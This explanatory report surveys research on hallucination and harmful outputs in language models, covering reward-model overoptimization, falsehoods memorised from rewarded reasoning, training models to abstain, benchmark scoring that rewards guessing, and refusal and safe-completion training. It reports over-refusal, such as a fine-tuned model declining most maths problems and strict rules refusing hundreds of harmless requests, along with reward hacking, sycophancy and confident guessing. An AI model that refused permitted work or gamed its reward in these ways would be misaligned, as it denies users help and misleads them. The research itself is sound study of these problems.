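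At first both scores rose. After a certain point, the smaller model's score continued to rise while the large model's score fell. Gao and colleagues described the large model's score with two formulas:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the large model's score, and d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from the starting model's. The constant α describes the initial benefit, and β describes how quickly the benefit disappears. This β is unrelated to the weight of the penalty for drift.

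The first formula covers a simple alternative to training, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is about 0.74 when choosing from 6 answers and reaches its maximum of 1 at 148. With 22,000 answers it drops to 0.75, because almost all the extra searching goes into finding answers that the reward model overrates.

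For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. For best of n, the researchers fitted the formula on choices among up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on choices among 60,000.

Random error in the scores can explain only part of this. If a score is the true quality plus noise, noise probably raised the highest score, so that answer is likely to be worse than its score suggests. When quality and noise vary equally and each follows a bell curve, quality still rises, but only half as much as the score. For quality to fall, the reward model must make a different kind of error, such as overrating a style of answer that was rare in its training data.

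Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using a language model with 6 billion weights instead of 1.2 billion made little difference to where quality peaked. The penalty for drift worked like stopping the training early and didn't produce better answers at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

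DPO can also overoptimize, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted methods like DPO when GPT-4 judged quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Both studies used a model in place of human judges, so they show how far training departs from that model's judgements, not from the truth. A developer who wants to know when to stop training needs fresh judgements from people who can check the answers, because the reward model's score keeps rising past the turning point.

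### Rewards that check only the final answer

When a program checks only the final answer, flattery and persuasive argument don't increase the model's reward. But models now often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and rewarding the final answer reinforces everything in that chain, including any false statements.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn the false statements they write while reasoning. In their example, a model reasoning about the world's highest mountain first writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then rejects this and answers correctly. Trying and rejecting ideas helps a model solve mathematical problems, but when the task is to recall a fact, it may only add falsehoods to the text that training reinforces.

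They trained six open models on 3,609 questions from each of two sets, QuALITY and TriviaQA. For QuALITY, they first taught base models the contents of its articles and stories, then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For TriviaQA, which contains general-knowledge questions, they started from finished models and used only reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1-mini checked reasoning that had ended in a correct answer against the stories or web pages and extracted the false statements.

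For each false statement, the researchers wrote a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one of four options. If a model had claimed that Everest was in Arizona, the question would ask where Everest is. The memorisation score for a falsehood h is

m(h) = average recall of h after training on it − recall of h just before

Recall is 1 if the model picks the falsehood and 0 if it doesn't. For comparison, the researchers collected unrewarded falsehoods that the same models produced on questions outside the training set. The table gives the average change in recall, in percentage points.

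| Model | QuALITY, rewarded | QuALITY, not rewarded | TriviaQA, rewarded | TriviaQA, not rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.85 | 0.89 | 3.19 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.14 | 0.24 | 3.71 | −0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.52 | 0.58 | 3.56 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.44 | 0.56 | 3.77 | −0.23 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 5.11 | −0.02 | 4.24 | 0.66 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.88 | 0.55 | 5.58 | 0.14 |
| Average | 5.66 | 0.47 | 4.01 | −0.13 |

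Across both sets, recall rose by 4.83 points for rewarded falsehoods and 0.17 points for the others. The increase is modest for any one falsehood, but between about 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained at least one.

Retracting a falsehood made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted falsehoods differed by at most 0.18 points in any model, and by about 0.08 on average. The training method gives the whole text one reward, so it makes both the false sentence and the sentence that rejects it more likely.

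Falsehoods from harder questions generally had higher memorisation scores. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this is because the training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question, so a correct attempt counts for more when the others fail. If one of eight attempts is correct, its standardised reward is 2.65, compared with 0.38 for each correct attempt when seven are correct. Any falsehood in the single correct attempt therefore gets about seven times as much reinforcement. The extra reinforcement is useful when the attempt contains a new method of proof, but not when the model happened to recall a fact, because there is no method to learn.

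After training on the falsehoods, the models also became less likely to reject them. When the researchers replaced one of the other wrong options with "None of the above", the share of questions on which models chose it fell by an average of 7.23 points. A second pass through the training questions did not make the models forget what they had memorised. Adding a penalty for drift lowered the memorisation score on QuALITY by only 0.52 points.

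As Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge, a model that picks a falsehood from a multiple-choice list may never state it when answering freely, so a rise of 4.83 points on the test does not mean that 4.83% more of its answers will be false. They also measured the probability that the models would write each falsehood in response to the original question, which is closer to ordinary use. After training, this probability rose sharply for rewarded falsehoods but not for the others.

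The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, because the models never trained on the questions behind the unrewarded falsehoods. Some of the difference may come from training on a question at all. After two passes of training, scores on new questions had risen by an average of 8.93% for QuALITY and 3.22% for TriviaQA. A developer looking only at those scores would miss the memorised falsehoods.

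OpenAI's early reasoning models show that better reasoning does not always reduce false statements. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures, the 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. Yet o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1 (59% against 47%), because it made more claims, both true and false. These figures do not show whether memorised falsehoods contributed.

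Later models did not all continue this trend. GPT-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini on SimpleQA, mainly because it declined more often, but GPT-5.5 still hallucinated on more than a third of questions in the test reported by The Decoder. The tests differ, so their results are not directly comparable.

### Giving raters something to check

If raters reward errors because they can't check answers, one remedy is to give them evidence. *WebGPT* (Nakano et al., 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser and had it collect passages to support its answers, so raters could compare the two. GopherCite (Menick et al., 2022) supports an answer with a quotation copied word for word from a source. Sparrow, a dialogue system (Glaese et al., 2022), could show evidence from a web search beside its reply, and its raters also judged whether it had broken specific rules.

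Short quotations matter because raters have little time. The passages in Wen and colleagues' reading test averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, so a rater would have to read well over 1,000 words a minute to finish one in three minutes. A rater can read a 100-word quotation in half a minute and spend the rest of the time deciding whether it supports the answer.

Wen and colleagues' trained model sometimes defended a wrong answer by quoting selectively from the right passage. A rater who sees only the quoted sentences can't tell what the model left out or whether the source itself is wrong. Training on such raters' judgements should therefore reduce unsupported claims more reliably than factual errors. It may also reward answers that are easy to support with a quotation over better answers that draw on several sources.

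Adding raters makes the majority judgment more accurate only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If five raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, as might happen with a widely believed myth, the majority is right only 41% of the time.

Changing what the reward model reads can also help. Sharma and colleagues had the Claude 2 reward model choose among 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. It chose truthful answers more often when they added a request for truthful answers to the conversation before scoring, but there was still a lot of room for improvement. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without the request chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge, which failed only when none of the 4,096 answers was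 truthful.

### Rewarding factual support

A developer can also make factual support part of the reward. Software splits an answer into claims, looks for evidence about each and counts how many the evidence supports. The developer can use these scores to pick the better of two answers and train on the pair with DPO, or use them directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Tian and colleagues (2024) worked on this kind of factuality tuning, and Lin and colleagues (2024) on a related method called FLAME. Atmakuru and Goyal conclude from such work that it is important to train a model on its own answers, scored for accuracy, rather than on reference answers full of facts it doesn't know. Training on unfamiliar facts can increase hallucination, as Gekhman and colleagues found for supervised fine-tuning. Choosing among a model's own answers favours the facts it already tends to get right.

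The choice of score determines how much detail the model leaves out. Suppose a model can write three biographies of the same person. The short one has 4 supported claims and no unsupported ones, the medium one has 16 and 4, and the long one has 30 and 15.

| Reward | Short | Medium | Long | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 100% | 80% | 67% | Short |
| Supported minus unsupported | 4 | 12 | 15 | Long |
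| Supported minus 2 × unsupported | 4 | 8 | 0 | Medium |
| Supported minus 5 × unsupported | 4 | −4 | −45 | Short |

Rewarding only the share of claims that are supported favours a short answer that leaves out most of what the reader might want to know. Counting supported claims avoids this but can favour a long answer with many errors, or one padded with true but irrelevant facts. A separate reward for relevance or helpfulness can discourage padding, but it again relies on a judge who may prefer a well-written error. No weighting of these rewards suits every use. A medical assistant should probably give a shorter answer to avoid an error, while someone collecting ideas to check later may prefer a longer one.

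Newer methods also verify individual sentences of a model's reasoning, where Atmakuru and Goyal found the memorised falsehoods. Their examples include work by Chen and colleagues (2025) and by Li and Ng (2026). This addresses the weakness of rewarding only the final answer, but longer reasoning takes more work to check, and the checker has its own biases. It may reject a true claim because it finds no source, or accept a false one because a website repeats it.

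False statements that the model later retracts are also difficult to handle. If the checker penalises every false sentence, the model may stop considering possibilities that turn out to be wrong, which it needs to do in mathematics and programming. But training may continue to reinforce retracted falsehoods if the checker ignores them. Atmakuru and Goyal leave this problem open.

Checking an answer claim by claim can also miss a wrong conclusion drawn from correct facts. Hu and colleagues described two similar scientists' lives in one paragraph, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models which scientist matched. Across 2,925 questions and eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many of the cases where a model chose wrongly, it answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. A reward for factual support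 would correct little in those separate answers, so catching the error also requires checking whether the conclusion follows from the facts.

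## Can a model be trained to say that it does not know?

Developers can train a model to decline many of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. In one experiment, a small open model rewarded only for accuracy answered 37% of questions correctly and 63% wrongly. When training also rewarded abstention, correct answers fell to 31% and wrong answers to 21%. Developers have often had little reason to accept fewer correct answers, because most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

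### Questions that more knowledge cannot answer

A larger model or a search engine can supply many missing facts, but not a birthday that nobody has published. Other questions have no answer because they are ambiguous or ask about something that never happened. Kalai and colleagues point out that such questions keep accuracy below 100% however good a model becomes. A model can still avoid answering them wrongly by saying that it does not know.

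Recognising ignorance can be easier than acquiring knowledge. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline every question asked in Māori. A model that knows some Māori has to judge which questions it can answer, so learning more can make it harder to abstain correctly.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above 0. A model that picks random dates for 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know will get about 3 right and 997 wrong, and will outscore a model that declines to answer.

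Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' messages on a 10-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented details.

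Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so the scores can influence a model even if nobody trains it on the test. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, the less reliable model can score higher when only accuracy is measured. Kalai and colleagues ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on it twice, first with the questions alone and then with a statement that only correct answers would earn credit, so the models should guess if unsure.

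| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini again had higher accuracy but far more errors. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so less knowledge does not explain its lower accuracy on the plain questions. Guessing raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, which suggests that it had mostly declined questions it would have answered wrongly.

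### The confidence at which answering pays

A penalty for errors can make guessing unprofitable. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. A model with a probability p of being right can expect an answer to score

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p × (1 + L) is greater than L, or when p > L / (1 + L). If t is the lowest confidence at which the developer wants an answer, setting t = L / (1 + L) and solving for the penalty gives

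L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The table shows the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence. Where the score is negative, the model should abstain.

| Penalty | Threshold | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

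The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues contrast a wrong guess about what an acronym stands for with an invented limit on how much a lift can carry. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts 1 for every error, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% confident. That threshold is too low for a question about a lift's load limit.

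The threshold also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Training that damages calibration, as RLHF did with GPT-4, can therefore make even a well-chosen penalty less effective.

Exams for people have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an "open rubric". A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The rule can also reward abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0.75 and an error earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

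### Four models with and without a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues tested whether a stated rule would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and compared the models' ordinary answers with answers filtered by a consistency check. In the check, the model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

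In each cell of the table, the first number is the average score without the check and the second is the score with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
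| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the first two columns also give the error rates. Without a stated rule, the check cut errors from about 28% to 9% for Gemini, 44% to 14% for GPT-5, 47% to 15% for Grok and 30% to 20% for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, the check raised every score.

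The improvement in accuracy under the stated rule came from having the models choose the better of their two answers, not from abstaining, because the instructions in that condition told them always to answer. The second column also shows that a penalty favours the check even when the models aren't told about the penalty. Even without the check, stating the rule raised the scores of GPT-5 and Grok under a penalty of 1, because the models adjusted their own behaviour.

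The check runs the model three times for each question, and it misses any error that appears in both answers. Developers may therefore prefer to train a model to recognise when to abstain.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (2023) introduced a method that uses supervised fine-tuning:

1. The model answers each question in a training set, and software compares the answers with the reference answers.
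2. The developer keeps the reference answers for the questions the model got right and marks the others as beyond its knowledge.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer the first group and to express ignorance about the second.

This avoids training the model to state facts it doesn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues found can increase hallucination.

The result depends on how the developer decides what the model knows. With a single attempt, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time has a 40% chance of being labelled "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version of the method that gave the model 256 attempts and marked a question as unknown only if all of them were wrong. A question that the model gets right 1% of the time then has a 92% chance of counting as known. If it does, training teaches the model to answer a question it nearly always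 gets wrong.

Models trained this way may also decline questions they can answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes this partly to similar questions with conflicting labels. For example, a model might correctly give the birthday of one minor composer but not of another. The model represents the two questions almost identically, but it is trained to answer one with a date and the other with "I don't know". It may learn to decline both.

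### Separate rewards for abstentions and errors

Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained another version with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

They used GRPO, the training method in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment. GRPO takes a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. The table shows the results for three possible groups of eight answers under the three-way reward.

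| Answers in the group | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 abstentions, 4 wrong | – | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 right, 2 abstentions, 4 wrong | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 4 right, 2 abstentions, 2 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

Training encourages abstention when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, and discourages it when the reverse is true. This is the 50% threshold that a penalty of 1 should produce. Nobody has to label in advance which questions the model knows, and the boundary can move as the model improves. When Wei and colleagues added a bonus for abstaining on questions they had marked as unknown before training, results were slightly worse, perhaps because those labels were out of date.

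With the two-way reward, the four abstentions and four wrong answers in the first group would all score −1, so training would not favor one over the other. Training would reinforce guessing whenever a guess was right. In the experiment, abstentions quickly fell to almost zero.

The three-way reward can also fail. *KARL* (2026) reports that models may abstain too much early in training and never recover. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly seven times and abstains once. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty, so the abstention gets +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. A milder penalty would therefore not help in this case. If the model then starts to abstain every time, all eight rewards are the same and it stops learning from that question.

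Wei and colleagues' models did not collapse in this way, so the risk probably depends on the model and on how hard the training questions are. *KARL* proposes rewards that account for the limits of the model's knowledge. *TIAR* (2026) adapts training to the difficulty of each question, so the developer does not have to set a level of risk by hand.

### The cost in correct answers

Wei and colleagues tested two models, each with and without retrieved documents, on four sets of factual questions. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B. The "no answer" percentages are what remains after subtracting the right and wrong answers.

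| Training | Without documents: right | Wrong | No answer | With documents: right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

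Without documents, training with the three-way reward lowered the model's errors by 32.6 percentage points and its right answers by only 1.1. This before-and-after comparison understates the loss of right answers, because reinforcement learning also made the model better at answering, as the results with the two-way reward show. Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward led to 42.8 points fewer errors and 5.7 points fewer right answers. The three-way reward is the better choice if an error does more than about 13% as much harm as a right answer does good.

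R-Tuning had a larger drawback. Without documents, it reduced errors by 19.6 points but also reduced correct answers by 12.2 points. The comparison is clearer for the other model, Qwen2.5 7B, because its error rates were similar under both methods, at 11.3% with R-Tuning and 12.9% with the three-way reward. It answered 9.8% of the questions correctly with R-Tuning and 18.6% with the three-way reward, so the version trained with the three-way reward was better at choosing which questions to decline.

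A developer can adjust the trade-off between answering and abstaining by changing the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns a, a correct answer still earns 1 and a wrong answer −1, then answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct, p, is above (1 + a) / 2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a on CRAG, the question set they had used for training, with retrieved documents.

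| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of errors and 1.1 points of right answers. Raising it again removed only 3.6 points of errors but also removed 6.1 points of right answers. The first abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers, but later ones replaced more right answers than wrong ones, which makes sense only where errors do serious harm.

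Both models are small and belong to older families. Language models also graded the answers, although three different graders gave similar results.

### Transfer to new subjects

*R-Tuning* calls the ability to decline a "meta-skill" that does not depend on the task. Wei and colleagues' results support this for factual questions. They trained their models only on CRAG, but the three-way reward also reduced errors on the other three sets. Without documents, Llama's errors fell from 53.9% to 18.9% on HotPotQA, while its correct answers fell only from 34.0% to 33.2%.

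A test on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, separated the methods much more sharply.

| Training on factual questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| Three-way reward | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

After R-Tuning, the model declined nine out of ten maths problems, most of which it could have solved before. The tendency to decline had transferred to maths without the ability to tell when declining was appropriate. The "I don't know" examples are not entirely to blame, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same subject also ruined the model's maths. If R-Tuning damaged that ability too, some of the abstentions may have been justified. The model trained with the three-way reward kept its mathematical ability and declined few problems, but it still got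 12.7% wrong. Its errors fell by only 3.6 points, so the transfer to maths was modest.

### Error rates without search

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, tests models' knowledge and how often they guess when they lack the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

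The hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, like the 86% reported for GPT-5.5, is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A model that gets 5 of 100 questions right, gets 1 wrong and declines 94 has a hallucination rate of about 1%, but its main score is only 4. A model can therefore have a low rate without knowing much. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the ranking, at 1%.

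When Jackson and colleagues published their paper in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

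Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives a much lower figure for Carbon, but may have confused Carbon with Argon. Voss also wrongly presents the figure as a share of all the questions.

Carbon's score and hallucination rate imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 answers 68% correctly and 22% incorrectly, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 69%. Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is. The table shows their approximate scores, in points per 100 questions.

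| Penalty for an error | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 17 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point, and Carbon is better if the penalty is larger. These calculations are based on the assumption that the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty, but Fable 5.1 might answer fewer if it were told the penalty.

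Two earlier Google models show how much abstention alone can raise a score. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 33, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. Artificial Analysis measured almost the same accuracy for both, 56% and 55%, so nearly all of the improvement came from a drop of about 20 percentage points in wrong answers.

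The questions are difficult, so these error rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Some of the questions are public, and developers could have trained on them, but Artificial Analysis found almost no difference between models' scores on the public and private questions.

### Causes other than scoring

Scoring can't be the only cause of hallucination, since base models make errors before anyone tests or rewards them. It also doesn't fully determine how a finished model behaves. When AA-Omniscience launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the high positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. All three companies faced the same popular leaderboards but had made different trade-offs between accuracy and hallucination.

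The case study by Kalai and colleagues also contains evidence that better incentives are not enough. They repeated it with stated rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the consistency check they all scored below zero at both levels, which is worse than if they had declined every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

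The models may have failed because earlier training had taught them to guess, or because they could not tell which of their answers were wrong. The case study cannot distinguish between these explanations. It shows which method a scoring rule would favour, but not whether past leaderboards caused developers to release models that guess.

Wei and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that incentives matter, because they trained the same model on the same questions and changed only the reward. The large fall in errors shows that a reward for accuracy alone can cause a model to answer when it does not know. But even with the better reward, Llama still answered about a fifth of the questions incorrectly. Training can also discourage abstention in other ways. For example, Atmakuru and Goyal found that models became less likely to reject falsehoods that had been rewarded in training.

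Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated rules also have a practical limit, because users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. Someone who asks how many people a lift can carry will not add that a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model has to infer from the question that a guess could be dangerous. A three-way score also does not account for a reply such as "I would guess eight, but check the sign in the lift", which may be more useful than a bare number or a refusal.

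## How far do these methods reduce harmful outputs?

In developers' own tests, leading models now refuse or redirect most openly harmful requests. Ambiguous requests are harder to handle, because rules that prevent more harmful answers usually also block more legitimate requests. Supplying a model with documents can reduce hallucination, but it can also make harmful answers more common.

Unlike a model that abstains because it lacks the answer, a model that refuses may know it. Rewarding accuracy does not prevent harmful answers, because they can be accurate. The model has to judge what its answer would help someone do, then decide whether to withhold it, give part of it or direct the person elsewhere.

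### Separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness

InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first during training, and the model produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. For the first set, people asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the second, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which the researchers treated as the worse one in training.

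Training on both sets made the model more helpful and less harmful, but the two aims often conflicted. A flat refusal is nearly always the less harmful answer, so a reward model that gives harmlessness too much weight will favour refusals even when a question only sounds dangerous.

### AI feedback from written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the human judgements of harmlessness with a language model's. First, a model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using a principle from a written list and rewrote it. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to give the rewritten answers directly. Next, the model wrote pairs of answers, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness.

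The resulting assistant was less evasive because it explained its objections to harmful requests. The method also makes a policy easier to revise. If a model refuses too often, its developers can rewrite a principle and generate new comparisons without paying people to repeat thousands of judgements.

Written principles still leave hard choices. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes how OpenAI rebuilt its written principles around five values, including minimising harm, being honest and being faithful to human intent, and points out that these values frequently conflict. He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

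### Reasoning over a written policy

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, teaches a model to apply a written policy while it reasons. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the procedure. Each training prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy, and each category has a specification of which answers are safe. The developers add the specification to the prompt and record the model's reasoning and answer. A judge model, also given the specification, discards unsafe answers.

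Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the original prompt, the recorded reasoning and the answer, without the specification, so that it learns to recall the policy by itself. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that depends on whether the model was right to refuse. Guan and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), reported that it made models harder to manipulate and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

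The model still had to either answer or refuse, and which it did could depend on the wording of the request. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the same technical information about igniting a material used in fireworks, using two different wordings. It answered the neutral version in full but refused the one that sounded more like a request for instructions.

### A stricter rule for one question about medicine

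Suppose 1,000 customers ask a pharmacy's AI assistant how many of their tablets would be dangerous. Of these, 980 have a harmless reason, such as having lost count of the day's doses, and 20 intend to hurt themselves or someone else. They all ask the same question, so the assistant has to estimate the risk from the rest of the conversation. It refuses if the estimate is above a limit the developer sets.

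| Rule | Harmful requests answered, out of 20 | Harmless requests refused, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12 | 5 |
| Moderate | 6 | 50 |
| Strict | 1 | 400 |

Moving from the lenient rule to the moderate one prevents 6 harmful answers and adds 45 needless refusals. This is worthwhile if a harmful answer is more than 7.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. Moving to the strict rule prevents only 5 more harmful answers and adds 350 refusals, so a harmful answer would have to be more than 70 times as bad.

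Needless refusals can also be dangerous. A parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets needs to know whether to call an ambulance. A flat refusal may leave a customer who is thinking of suicide without help.

A rule requiring accuracy doesn't prevent all harmful outputs. According to Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's policy for Gemini 4 Argon bans medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus but permits advice that agrees with it. That would stop the assistant from inventing a safe dose, but it may still let the assistant state a dangerous dose if there is consensus on what that dose is.

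### Limiting what an answer contains

With GPT-5, OpenAI began to base safety training on what a model's answers contain instead of whether a request seems malicious, an approach Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion training. The model learns to answer harmless questions fully, leave operational detail out of answers on riskier subjects, and refuse when even a partial answer would be unsafe. When it refuses, it should give a reason and suggest alternatives.

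OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing so that an answer now breaks the rules if it would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not detailed instructions. If a user clearly states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse to give even the overview.

In reinforcement learning, each answer earns the reward

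r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. If an answer is a severe violation, its safety score is 0, so its overall score is 0 however helpful it is. The table applies the formula to the question about tablets, with invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
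| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
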